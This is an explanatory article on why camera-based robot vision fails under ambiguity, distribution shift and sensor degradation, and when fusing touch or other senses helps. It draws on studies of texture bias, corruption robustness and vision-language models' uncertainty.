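# Why robot vision misreads ambiguous scenes, and whether touch, sound and physical feedback help

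## What a camera cannot settle, and why a second sense might

Robot vision is the use of camera images by a machine to work out what surrounds it and what to do next. Robot arms use it to find parts in a bin, cars to find lanes and pedestrians, and household machines to steer round table legs. Since the 2010s, most robot vision has used deep learning. Engineers train a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, on examples of cups instead of writing rules for recognising them.

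Such systems fail in ways that can look strange to a bystander. A gripper may close on the reflection of a spoon, or a car may slow down for a stop sign printed on an advertisement. A common proposal is to add a sense that works by different physics, such as touch, sound, radar or feedback from the machine's own joints and motors (proprioception). Engineers call each kind of sensor input a modality, and they use the term fusion for combining several modalities into one estimate or decision. Whether fusion helps depends a good deal on why the camera went wrong, and understanding that requires a rough idea of how the system turns pixels into movement.

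### From pixels to a label or a movement

The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. It multiplies these by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums (often one that turns negative numbers into zero) and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The network ends by producing a score for each label the designers chose, such as cup, bowl or spoon. A last step rescales the scores to be positive and add up to one, so people read them as probabilities. During training, a program compares the scores with the correct label for each example and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this many millions of times.

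Because of the rescaling, the scores add up to one for any image, even one that shows an object not on the list or no object at all. A score of 0.97 for "cup" means only that "cup" scored far higher than the other labels. The image may still have contained too little information to identify the object.

Many current systems use a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches. The transformer turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. Each layer then scores how relevant every patch is to every other, which it learns to do in training, and updates each patch's list with an average of all the lists, weighted by those scores. A patch showing a handle can therefore use information from a patch showing a rim on the far side of the picture, from the first layer onwards.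 Older image networks slide small filters across the picture, so their early layers relate each pixel only to its neighbours.

A network that outputs a movement instead of a label is called a policy, the learned program that turns sensor readings into a robot's next action. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write it as π(x) = u, where x is the state and u is the action. For a robot arm, x might be two camera images and the joint angles, and u might be seven numbers: three to shift the hand, three to rotate it and one to open or close the gripper. Several times a second, the robot carries out the action, takes new images and runs the policy again.

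The most common way to get such a policy is imitation learning, in which a person demonstrates the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy so that its outputs for the recorded sensor readings are as close as possible to the person's actions, measured for instance by the mean squared difference.

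Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, describe a progression from hand-written rules through deep learning and imitation to the present practice of building on large language and vision-language models. Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, come from this latest approach. Developers take a model pretrained on vast numbers of images and texts and train it further on robot demonstrations, until it can turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into movements. The model learns a lot from pretraining about what things look like and what people call them, but much less about how they feel. Nazari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning*, observe that modern policies are still mostly built around vision, with touch often added as an extra.

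### Ambiguity, distribution shift and sensor degradation

People often describe a vision system as "confused", but the word covers at least three problems that need different solutions.

A closed, opaque milk carton looks the same to a kitchen robot's camera whether it is full or empty. A sensor reading is ambiguous when it fits several states of the world like this, and no processing of that reading alone can settle which is true. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. The odds of full against empty after seeing the image equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the image's probability if the carton is full to its probability if the carton is empty. Here that ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. If nine in ten cartons in the training data were full, a well-trained network will output a 90% probability of full every time, and so would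 a better network.

Ambiguity is often less obvious than that, because the assumption that resolves it is usually right. *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration* (Landy, Banks and Knill, 2011), a review of how people combine sensory evidence, gives the example of an ellipse in an image, which may be a circle seen at a slant or an oval seen face on. In the paper's illustration, 90% of elliptical objects in the world are circles, so a viewer who assumes a circle is usually right but misjudges the tilt of an oval dish.

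A robot can resolve ambiguity by taking another measurement that comes out differently in the states it needs to tell apart. If it lifts the carton and the reading from its wrist is 100 times more likely for an empty carton than for a full one, odds of 9 to 1 that the carton is full become odds of 100 to 9 that it is empty. The new measurement can be ambiguous on its own and still help. Landy and colleagues give the example of judging an object's depth from front to back. The depth that fits a given image motion grows in proportion to the viewing distance, while the depth that fits a given difference between the two eyes' images grows roughly with the square of the distance. Suppose the motion fits any depth equal to 0.1 times the distance, and the difference between the eyes fits any depth equal to 0.05 times the distance squared (in metres). Neither measurement alone determines the depth,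 but together they fit only a distance of 2 metres and a depth of 20 centimetres.

Distribution shift is a different problem, in which a network's inputs differ systematically from those it was trained on. For example, a warehouse arm trained on pictures of cardboard boxes may encounter bottles in clear shrink-wrap. The camera works, and the image contains enough information for a warehouse worker to see where to grip, but the training did not determine what the network should output for such images. The solution is to train on them or, failing that, to have the robot detect unfamiliar input and stop.

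Policies have a version of this problem that labelling networks don't, because a policy's outputs affect its later inputs. Gammelli and colleagues describe how a cloned policy makes a small error that takes it slightly off the demonstrator's path, where it has fewer examples to draw on, so it makes a larger error and drifts further. One remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the robot runs its own policy, an expert gives the correct action for each state the robot reached, and the policy is retrained with those answers added to the training set. In another method, the robot estimates its own confidence and requests a demonstration when the estimate falls below a threshold. This second method is only as good as the confidence estimate, and the scores that always add up to one are a poor basis for it.

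Sensor degradation removes information before the network receives it. Steam from a pot, low sun in the lens or a thumbprint on the glass can all cause it. A robot's hand can also block the camera's view, as when its fingers close around a screw and hide it. Nazari and colleagues refer to this kind of occlusion when they note that vision degrades through contact. Training on steamy images can teach a network to make better use of the information that remains, but it cannot recover what the camera never captured. Getting that information requires restoring the view, by wiping or shading the lens or moving the camera, or using a sensor whose signal gets through.

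A rough test for the cause of a misreading is to show the image to a careful person. If the person can read it, the likely fault is distribution shift. If the person can't, but a clean camera with an unobstructed view from the same spot would have produced a readable image, the fault is degradation. If even that camera would not have helped, the scene was ambiguous. Real failures mix these causes. Fog, for example, removes detail from an image and also makes it unlike the sunny images in the training set.

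A second sense addresses ambiguity and degradation directly, and distribution shift less directly. It helps with distribution shift if the new sensor's readings still resemble the data used to train the model that interprets them, but an object that looks unlike anything in the training data may well feel unfamiliar too.

### What people do with eyes and hands

The best-known argument for fusion comes from the study of human perception. Someone who looks at an object while holding it has two estimates of its size, and neither is exact. The question is how to blend them. Call their variances v₁ and v₂, variance being the square of the standard deviation, which is the typical size of the error. Give the first estimate a weight w and the second the remainder, 1 − w. If the errors are independent, the variance of the blend is w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂. This is smallest when w = v₂/(v₁ + v₂), which amounts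 to weighting each estimate in proportion to 1/variance. Put that weight back into the expression and the fused variance comes out as

(v₁ × v₂)/(v₁ + v₂),

which is less than either variance alone.

In 2002 the psychologists Ernst and Banks tested whether people behave like this. As Landy and colleagues describe the experiment, participants judged the height of a raised bar, which they saw as a three-dimensional pattern of random dots and felt through force-feedback devices on the index finger and thumb. The experimenters first measured the smallest difference in height that participants could detect by sight alone and by touch alone, and used this to compute the variance of each sense. Then they presented both together, sometimes making the seen and felt heights slightly different, and measured where between the two the judgement fell. They also made the dots noisier in steps. When the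 picture was clean, judgements stayed close to the seen height. As the noise rose, judgements moved towards the felt height, about as far as the formula predicts.

The evidence for this famous result is somewhat weaker than its reputation suggests. Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, replotted the thresholds and compared the formula with a cruder strategy of using whichever sense is better at the moment. The two predictions were too close to tell apart by eye at three of the four noise levels. They clearly separated only at the level where sight and touch were about equally reliable, and that comparison rested on four participants, with no statistical test of the difference. A person who switched between the senses, using each as often as the formula would weight it, would give the same average answer as one who fused them, but with exactly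 double the variance. The accounts therefore have to be distinguished by the precision of the judgements, for which the evidence was weaker.

An engineer can program this formula into a robot whether or not the brain uses it, and it is correct wherever its assumptions hold. Suppose a robot is about to push a peg into a hole. The camera puts the peg 4 mm to the right of the hole's centre, with a standard deviation of 3 mm. A touch sensor in the fingertips puts it at 0 mm, with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The variances are 9 and 1, so the weights are 0.1 for the camera and 0.9 for touch. The fused estimate is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4 mm. Its variance is (9 × 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so its standard deviation is about 0.95 mm.

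Combining the two sensors gives 0.95 mm, compared with 1 mm for touch alone, a gain in precision of about 5%. Scarfe notes that combining two senses helps most when they are equally reliable, where it cuts the standard deviation by a factor of √2, and that the benefit shrinks quickly as their reliability diverges. If two sensors measure the same quantity and one is much more reliable, most of the benefit comes from that one.

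But the formula applies only when the sensors measure the same quantity, which Gammelli and colleagues call competitive fusion. It does not measure the value of what they call complementary fusion, where the sensors pick up different aspects of the world. Much of what touch offers a robot hand is complementary. The camera can find the peg from across the table, which fingertips cannot do, and the fingertips can detect the peg slipping, which may not show in any image.

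### When fusion makes the estimate worse

Now suppose a reflection on the metal shifts the same camera's reading by 10 mm. Because the reflection has a crisp edge, the software assigns the reading a standard deviation of only 0.5 mm. The peg is really at 0 mm, and touch reads 0 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, as before. The variances are 0.25 and 1, so the camera gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. The fused estimate is 8 mm out, although touch alone would have been correct. Its stated standard deviation is 0.45 mm, smaller than that of either sensor, so adding the camera has made the estimate less accurate while reducing its stated uncertainty.

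Most of the error came from the software overstating the camera's precision. If it had attached the correct uncertainty of 3 mm to the same bad reading, the camera's weight would have been 0.1 and the fused estimate only 1 mm off. Scarfe notes that the more reliable sense, meaning the one that varies less, is not necessarily the less biased one, so integration can produce estimates that are more precise but less accurate. The causes of misreading described earlier add to this problem, because a network given an unfamiliar or ambiguous scene may produce a steady, confident and wrong answer, and the formula gives steadier readings more weight.

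With two sensors, a system can at least notice when one may not be behaving as stated. The standard check squares the disagreement and divides it by its expected variance, which for independent sensors is v₁ + v₂. This gives 16/10 = 1.6 in the first peg example and 100/1.25 = 80 in the second. If both sensors were behaving as stated, the figure would stay below about 3.8 in 95% of cases, so the first example passes and the second fails. Gammelli and colleagues recommend using such checks to reject gross errors, and a running average of the same figure to detect a sensor that is slowly degrading. The system can then raise that sensor's stated variance.

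The check detects an error but doesn't identify which sensor is wrong. Landy and colleagues describe the same problem in human perception. Methods that discard outliers need many measurements, and two are too few to tell which one is the outlier. They propose specifying in advance how each cue tends to fail. A cue that is usually accurate but sometimes wildly off gets a probability curve with a narrow peak and long tails. When it nearly agrees with the other cue, the combined estimate falls between them. When the two are far apart, the long tails give the unreliable cue almost no influence, so the estimate stays close to the other cue. This would work well for the peg, provided the engineer foresaw that reflections cause more errors in cameras than in fingertip sensors.

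Both sensors may also be right. The camera may be measuring one peg while the fingertip rests on its neighbour, and any average of the two would then describe a peg that does not exist. In Landy and colleagues' account, the question of whether the two signals have a common source has to be settled before they are weighed. Ventriloquism depends on people answering that question wrongly. The voice and the dummy's moving mouth are close enough together that listeners hear the voice as coming from the dummy, but the effect vanishes when the two are far apart.

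Bias can also come from calibration and timing errors. A robot has to convert camera and touch readings to the same units and coordinates before averaging them, and the conversion depends on a calibration that, according to Gammelli and colleagues, shifts with temperature, wear and even software updates. They also give the example of a radar reading that arrives 30 milliseconds after the sensor took it. If a robot hand is moving at 20 centimetres a second and its software treats a reading that old as current, the error is 6 millimetres, twice the camera's standard deviation in the peg example.

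Combining even unbiased sensors can make an estimate worse if the software's figures for their reliability are out of date. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs*, a study of people judging size through hand tools, stresses that the weights have to change from moment to moment, because the reliability of sight changes with the viewing situation. If steam drifts across the peg, the camera's true standard deviation might rise from 3 mm to 12 mm while the software still assumes 3 mm. The weights then stay at 0.1 for the camera and 0.9 for touch, and the variance of the combined estimate is 0.01 × 144 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.25, a standard deviation of 1.5 mm. That is worse than the 1 mm from touch alone, and the software still reports a standard deviation of 0.95 mm.

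The remaining assumption is independence. Take two equally reliable senses, each with variance v, whose errors have correlation r, meaning that r is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Their average has variance (v + v + 2rv)/4, or

v(1 + r)/2.

If the two sensors' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), the variance halves. With r = 0.5 it falls by only a quarter, and with r = 1 it does not fall at all. Shared errors are common in robots. A wrist camera and a fingertip sensor may both rely on the arm's joint angles for their positions, so an error in the elbow angle shifts both readings the same way. Two cameras facing the sun also provide little independent evidence, because the same glare affects both.

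A system that treats dependent estimates as independent becomes overconfident. *State Estimation (2026)* gives the limiting case, in which fusing an estimate with a copy of itself as if the two were independent halves the stated variance without adding any information. Two robots that keep exchanging and fusing estimates in this way can keep shrinking the stated variance without taking any new measurements.

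When the correlation is unknown, a cautious alternative is covariance intersection. The ordinary formula adds the two values of 1/variance, while covariance intersection takes their weighted average: 1/v = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂, with ω between 0 and 1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics (2026)* works through the case of two estimates of variance 1. Ordinary fusion gives a variance of one half, and covariance intersection gives 1, which avoids reporting a gain that may not exist. For a single quantity and unequal sensors, the ω that gives the smallest variance puts all the weight on the sensor with the smaller stated variance. In the first peg example, that means trusting touch and ignoring the camera, which loses almost no precision. In the example with the reflection, it means trusting the camera entirely and missing by 10 mm, because covariance intersection guards against unknown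 correlation but not against bias.

The argument from human perception holds only if the senses are unbiased, the system has an accurate estimate of each one's current reliability, and their errors are largely independent. The designers of many current robots don't specify these quantities. Nazari and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which separate encoders (networks that condense raw readings) process images, touch and joint positions, and a further network learns to combine the results, sometimes by merely joining the lists of numbers end to end. Training then determines how much weight each sense gets, and the resulting policy can end up not using one of them at all. The same conditions still apply to these robots, but they are harder to check.

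### How much ten attempts can show

The case for adding a sense to a robot arm has to rest on experiments, which usually measure a success rate over rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, counted as a success or a failure. Rollouts are slow because somebody has to reset the scene each time, and ten or twenty per condition is common.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a policy's success rate precisely. If a policy succeeds in 8 of 10, its true success rate, the one it would show over thousands of attempts, might be 80%, but a policy with a true rate of 60% or 90% will also score 8 quite often. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, using a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. For 8 of 10, the Wilson interval, a standard version, runs from roughly 49% to 94%. For 80 of 100, it narrows to about 71%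 to 87%. Even 10 of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

A comparison between two policies is less certain than a single score, because chance affects both scores. If a camera-only policy succeeds in 6 of 10 trials and the same policy with touch succeeds in 8 of 10, the difference of twenty percentage points is weak evidence that touch helped. Two policies that each have a true success rate of 70%, run ten times each, will differ by two or more successes in about 46% of such experiments. Chance is a poor explanation for a jump from 1 of 10 to 9 of 10, because the confidence intervals, roughly 2% to 40% and 60% to 98%, do not overlap.

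The interval also accounts only for chance variation, and it assumes that the attempts are independent and made under the same conditions. It does not correct for an experimenter who puts the object in the same easy spot each time, or who resets the scene a little more carefully once the new sensor is on. And it applies only to the conditions of the test, so ten successes on a clean table under laboratory lights are almost no evidence of how the same robot would perform in a steamy kitchen.

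## Photograph recognition: texture, background and images with more than one reading

Researchers first measured these failures on photographs. Large samples are easy to test this way, because a program can run a network on 50,000 images without anyone resetting a scene. Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories, with about 1.3 million images for training and 50,000 held back for testing. By the late 2010s, the best networks were about as accurate as people on ordinary photographs of this kind. The networks did much worse when researchers altered the images in ways that people barely notice.

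### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, recognise a cat the way many researchers had assumed, by assembling edges into ears and ears into a head. The study used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 pictures whose shape and surface pointed to different answers, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people and four networks sorted the pictures into 16 everyday categories. The people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, which limited how long their brains could work on it and made the comparison with the networks fairer.

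When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, did so 22.1% of the time. Two other networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, scored 17.2% and 31.2%, and AlexNet, the oldest of the four, scored 42.9%. These percentages exclude many answers that matched neither, since some of the automatically generated pictures were hard for both people and networks.

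The networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which have no texture. That result is harder to interpret, because the networks had trained only on photographs, and these images differed from photographs in more than texture. The repainted pictures look much more like natural images, so they better isolate the conflict between texture and shape.

The preference for texture came from the training pictures, not the design of the network. Geirhos and colleagues made a copy of ImageNet in which they repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this copy went with the shape in 81% of the conflict cases. It also did well on ordinary photographs, with the right label among its top five guesses for 82.6% of them, compared with 92.9% for a network trained on ordinary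 photographs. That second network did poorly on the repainted photographs, scoring only 16.4%.

Texture alone is often enough to label an ImageNet photograph. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain an object's outline, and could not relate one patch to another. Its top five labels still included the right one for 70% of ordinary photographs. When they trained and tested the same design on the repainted images, the figure was 10%.

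### Why training produces shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. They argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning.

The way training error is calculated makes shortcuts likely. The usual measure of error for one image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Raising that label's score reduces the error at a rate of 1 − p. An untrained network with 1,000 labels starts with p near 0.001, so the rate is close to 1. If fur texture alone soon raises p to 0.99 on most cat photographs, the rate falls to 0.01, and further training on them does little to make the network learn a cat's outline as well.

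The formula does not distinguish between a cue that belongs to the object and one that only appears alongside it in the training set. If most of the cows in the photographs stand on grass, using grass as a cue lowers the error on cows. Similarly, if a robot with several senses can already predict the demonstrator's movements from camera images, training does little to make it use its other senses.

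Test images from the same source as the training images can't reveal that a network has learned a shortcut, because the shortcut works on them too. Detecting it requires images in which the cue the network relies on no longer predicts the label.

### Corrupted images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test that applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's held-back photographs, including sensor noise, motion blur, fog, frost and heavy image compression. Each corruption comes in five strengths, from barely visible to strong enough to make the image almost unreadable. The test therefore mixes distribution shift with sensor degradation.

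To score a network on one kind of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates at the five strengths and divide by the total for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average over all 15 kinds, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, so AlexNet's is 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, but it also makes fewer errors on clean photographs, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. A second measure therefore subtracts each network's clean error first, leaving only the errors that corruption added. On this measure ResNet-50 scored 105, which means corruption raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Better designs had made networks more accurate on photographs in general without making them less sensitive to corruption.

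The second measure somewhat penalizes accurate networks. If fog is so thick that both networks are guessing, the one that was better on clean photographs has lost more accuracy. Even so, some networks clearly improved on it. ResNeXt-101, a larger descendant of ResNet, scored 80.1. Training on repainted and ordinary photographs together also helped, lowering ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, even though the training set contained no fog, frost or sensor noise.

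Training on the corruptions themselves, an obvious remedy, has had disappointing results. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not carry over to other kinds. Adding synthetic fog to the training set may therefore do little to help a robot cope with steam or a greasy lens.

They also tested stability, which matters for a robot that receives a stream of images. When they changed the scale of a photograph slightly with each frame, the top answer from ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

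### Ordinary objects in unusual positions

Another regularity in web photographs is that people mostly photograph objects such as chairs upright, from the front and in rooms where they belong. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, removed this regularity by paying 5,982 online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. An app told each worker which of four rooms to use, which of 50 orientations to put the object in and which of three angles to photograph it from. The workers sent in 95,824 images, and the researchers discarded nearly half. In 23% of cases the worker had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object.

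The 50,000 images that remained are easy in most respects. The object is usually near the centre, and little or nothing covers it. Barbu and colleagues tested six networks dating from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 object types that also occur in ImageNet, and accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. The newer networks did better on both collections, but the gap between the collections did not close. In a preliminary check, seven people recognised about 95% of the objects. The images therefore contained enough information to identify the objects, and the drop in accuracy was almost entirely due to distribution shift.

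Barbu and colleagues also tried to identify which change lowered accuracy. ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 15 percentage points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between orientations and 15 between camera angles. The true gaps are probably smaller, because the analysis ranked the settings from best to worst separately for each type of object before averaging, and there were only about 40 images per object type and room. With samples that small, chance alone would put the best of four rooms roughly ten points or more above the worst.

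A little extra training helped less on ObjectNet than it usually does. ResNet-152 initially labelled 29% of the images correctly. Training it on eight ObjectNet images per object type raised this to 39%, and using 64 per type raised it to 50%. On 11 other image collections, eight images per type had added about 37 percentage points. However, Barbu and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer, and retraining the whole network might have helped more.

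Touch could help a robot recognize some of these objects, since a hammer feels much the same in a bathroom as in a kitchen. But it would help less if every hammer in the touch data had been picked up by the handle.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

All the networks in these experiments were convolutional, a design with built-in assumptions. A first-layer filter might cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, which gives it 27 weights. The network uses the same weights at every position, so an ear in the corner of the picture produces the same response as an ear in the middle. Each further layer of 3 by 3 filters widens the area that can influence one output by two pixels, so the network would need 50 layers to relate two points 100 pixels apart if it did not also shrink the image along the way.

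A vision transformer has much less built in. It first multiplies the 768 numbers in each 16-by-16 patch (256 pixels in three colours) by a learned matrix. Each layer then computes two lists of numbers for every patch, a query q and a key k, each of length d. The score for how relevant patch j is to patch i is

qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

which the layer rescales into positive weights that add up to one. Distance does not appear in the formula. The network has to learn from examples that neighbouring patches usually belong together. It also carries one extra list of numbers, the class token, which belongs to no patch. The class token gathers information from all the patches, and the network reads the label from it at the end.

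*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared transformers with ResNets of similar size trained on the same images. The result depended on the number of training images. With 1.3 million, the transformers were less robust than the ResNets, and making them larger did not help. With 12.8 million, most of the transformers became more robust, and with 300 million they beat the ResNets on most of the ImageNet-C corruptions. The pattern was the same for paintings and embroideries of ImageNet objects.

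In both families, accuracy on clean photographs predicted accuracy on altered ones well. Much of a design's apparent robustness may therefore come from better classification overall, which the transformers needed a very large training set to achieve. Transformers with patches of 32 by 32 pixels relied more on shape than those with 16 by 16, but they lost more accuracy when the researchers shifted and rotated the pictures.

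Transformers may have an advantage when something covers part of the object. *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) cites Naseer and colleagues (2021) for this.

Running both network designs is a poor substitute for a second sense, because they tend to fail on the same difficult photographs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested transformers on unaltered photographs that other researchers had collected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, and the transformers also did poorly. Errors caused by deliberate tampering were close to independent. Tiny pixel changes designed to fool one network lowered the accuracy of a network of the other type by at most 2.5 points. But a robot in a kitchen is far more likely to encounter a difficult image than a designed attack.

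### Vision-language models and the option to decline

Vision-language models take an image and a written question, then answer in text. They have trained on so many web images that it is hard to know which photographs are unfamiliar to them. *VLM Robustness* covers more than 60 of these models and more than 60 stand-alone image networks, but it is a set of unfinished research notes and therefore weak evidence. On variants of ImageNet, the vision-language models were on average more robust to the change in images than the stand-alone networks. Their robustness depended mainly on the image encoder, the part that turns pixels into numbers, and swapping the language model did not change the trend.

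More training images cannot settle what an ambiguous picture shows, so the useful response is to report the ambiguity. In *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2026) examined whether models do this. The figures here come from their 2025 preprint, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, which covers six models from 2024 and early 2025. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the differences between tasks are more informative than the absolute scores.

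The preprint's first experiment tested whether models could spot anomalies, meaning images that fit none of the categories offered. Wang and Nalisnick gave the models 3,000 ImageNet photographs and ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck, and told them to answer "unknown" if none applied. The correct answer was "unknown" for 1,200 of the photographs. In a parallel test, the models had to sort electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) into normal and abnormal. The set contained 1,000 real recordings and 500 random line drawings. The table shows the share of each group that the models rejected, calculated from the precision and recall that Wang and Nalisnick report. A perfect model would reject all the anomalies and none of the valid images.

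| Model | Photographs: anomalies rejected | Photographs: valid images rejected | ECGs: line drawings rejected | ECGs: real recordings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72% | under 1% | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 76% | 2% | 99% | under 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 78% | under 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97% | 1% | 97% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 99% | 2% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 2% | 100% | 89% |

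Larger models did better on photographs. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the model with 3 billion parameters missed about 260 of the 1,200 anomalies, while the 72-billion-parameter model missed about 17. This pattern did not hold for ECGs. GPT-4o-mini rejected every line drawing, but it also rejected 89% of the real recordings, so its answer of "unknown" barely helped distinguish the two.

Wang and Nalisnick describe this as over-rejection, but the models may have been following the instructions, which also allowed "unknown" for a recording that the model could not classify. A model that cannot tell a normal heartbeat from an abnormal one is right to answer "unknown". The scoring counts that answer as an error, but gives full marks to a model that accepts a real recording and then misdiagnoses it.

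Another experiment used 1,000 photographs at increasing levels of corruption. Wang and Nalisnick call these images ambiguous, although most of the difficulty comes from sensor degradation. When the prompt asked only for a category, accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. Some of the smaller models gave a very noisy photograph of a cat labels such as "dog" or "automobile". The researchers then told the models to answer "unknown" if they could not classify an image confidently. The models rejected more images as the corruption increased, and their accuracy on the images they did classify was much higher, and almost perfect in several settings.

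One sentence in the prompt, which gave the models permission to decline, therefore made a large difference. Even without it, their responses to a noisy image depended on how readable the image was, but they followed the instruction and picked a category. A robot policy that outputs seven numbers for an arm cannot decline unless its designers add that option.

The older models' results also depended on whether they wrote anything before answering. Qwen 2 rejected only 22% of the anomalous photographs when Wang and Nalisnick asked for the category alone, but 92% when they asked it to describe the picture first. The two strongest models scored 97% or more either way.

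The study's closest example of true ambiguity came from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape and sometimes disagree, for instance about whether a galaxy has spiral arms. Wang and Nalisnick had the models sort 5,000 of these images into four types, again with the option to decline. The models were less accurate on images where the volunteers had disagreed more. Declining hardly improved the accuracy of the remaining answers, and the models were not declining on the galaxies that divided the volunteers. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that a model can recognise doubtful cases only once it has learned a subject fairly well, and that these models had learned too little about galaxies.

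This matters for robots because factories and hospitals are full of specialised objects. A model that reliably declines to classify a noisy photograph of a cat may still label a partly inserted connector or an unfamiliar surgical clamp with high confidence.

### Measuring doubt from the variety of answers

A refusal doesn't show how uncertain a model is, so Wang and Nalisnick also looked for a graded measure of doubt. They had a model describe the same image 20 times with some randomness in the wording, turned each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the average similarity between the descriptions. Caption diversity is one minus that average. For photographs, it rose with the level of corruption and was higher for images that the model rejected. An engineer could therefore use it to estimate, without labelled data, whether a model is likely to decline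 when it should. For the galaxies, it stayed flat however much the volunteers had disagreed, from which one could correctly predict that the option to decline would not help there.

Relying on varied answers can miss ambiguous images, however. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied a related measure called semantic entropy, which groups a model's repeated answers by meaning and calculates −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If a model is shown the well-known drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, and answers "duck" ten times and "rabbit" ten times, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. If it answers "duck" all 20 times, the entropy is 0, as it would be for a photograph of a real duck. Huy and colleagues found that the image encoder can favour one reading so strongly that the answers stop varying, and the entropy then understates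 the uncertainty.

Rewording the question makes the answers vary again, but Huy and colleagues found that much of this variation comes from the wording rather than the picture. Their method keeps the question fixed, alters the image slightly, and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Across five models and five sets of image questions, it estimated uncertainty better than earlier methods.

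*CertainlyUncertain* is a larger test of the same ability, with 178,000 questions about images, in pairs of which one can be answered and the other cannot. Some of the pairs were made by digitally painting over the part of the picture that held the answer. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, a 2025 preprint by Azad, Hossain and colleagues, compared 18 vision-language models on six collections of image questions. It found that models that were more certain were also more accurate, but that estimates of uncertainty were worse on mathematics and reasoning than on other subjects.

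A robot could use such a measure of doubt to decide when to take another measurement, such as lifting the milk carton.

### From photographs to robot arms

It is tempting to choose a robot's vision network by its scores on photographs. Burns and colleagues tested how well that works. They took 15 pretrained networks and froze them, so that further training could not change their weights. On top of each they trained small policies by behaviour cloning for ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave and hammering a nail. With three random starting points and two camera positions per task, that made 60 policies for each network. They ran every policy in its training conditions and in ten altered versions of the scene, with different lighting, different surface textures or extra objects on the table, for about 9,000 evaluations under altered conditions. (Later tests of complete vision-language-action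 models also moved the camera.)

Four of the 15 networks were designed for robots, and several of these had been trained on first-person videos of people handling objects. The four did well in the training conditions, but under the altered conditions the best of them ranked seventh, behind networks with more conventional training.

Three common measures were poor predictors of robustness to the changes. ImageNet accuracy was only weakly related to robustness among the transformers. Shape bias, the share of conflict pictures that a network classifies by shape, correlated with robustness among the ResNets but not among the transformers. Success in the training conditions was a somewhat better predictor, but there were large exceptions. One transformer trained on videos of hands and objects fell from about 40% success in those conditions to under 7% after the changes.

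Among the transformers, how closely attention matched the outlines of objects did predict robustness. Burns and colleagues mapped the attention weights that the class token gives to each image patch in the last layer. They then compared this map with the true outline of the objects using the Jaccard index, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the attention covers 100 patches, the object covers 80, and 60 are common to both, the index is 60/120, or 0.5. Some of the networks had learned to outline objects without being trained to do so, and policies built on them held up best when the scene changed.

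In the simulations, the transformers with the highest index also kept the highest success rates as the number of extra objects rose to nine, even though a network that picks out objects could pick out the wrong one. This is a correlation across a handful of networks, and the index might be more a sign of good training than a cause of robustness.

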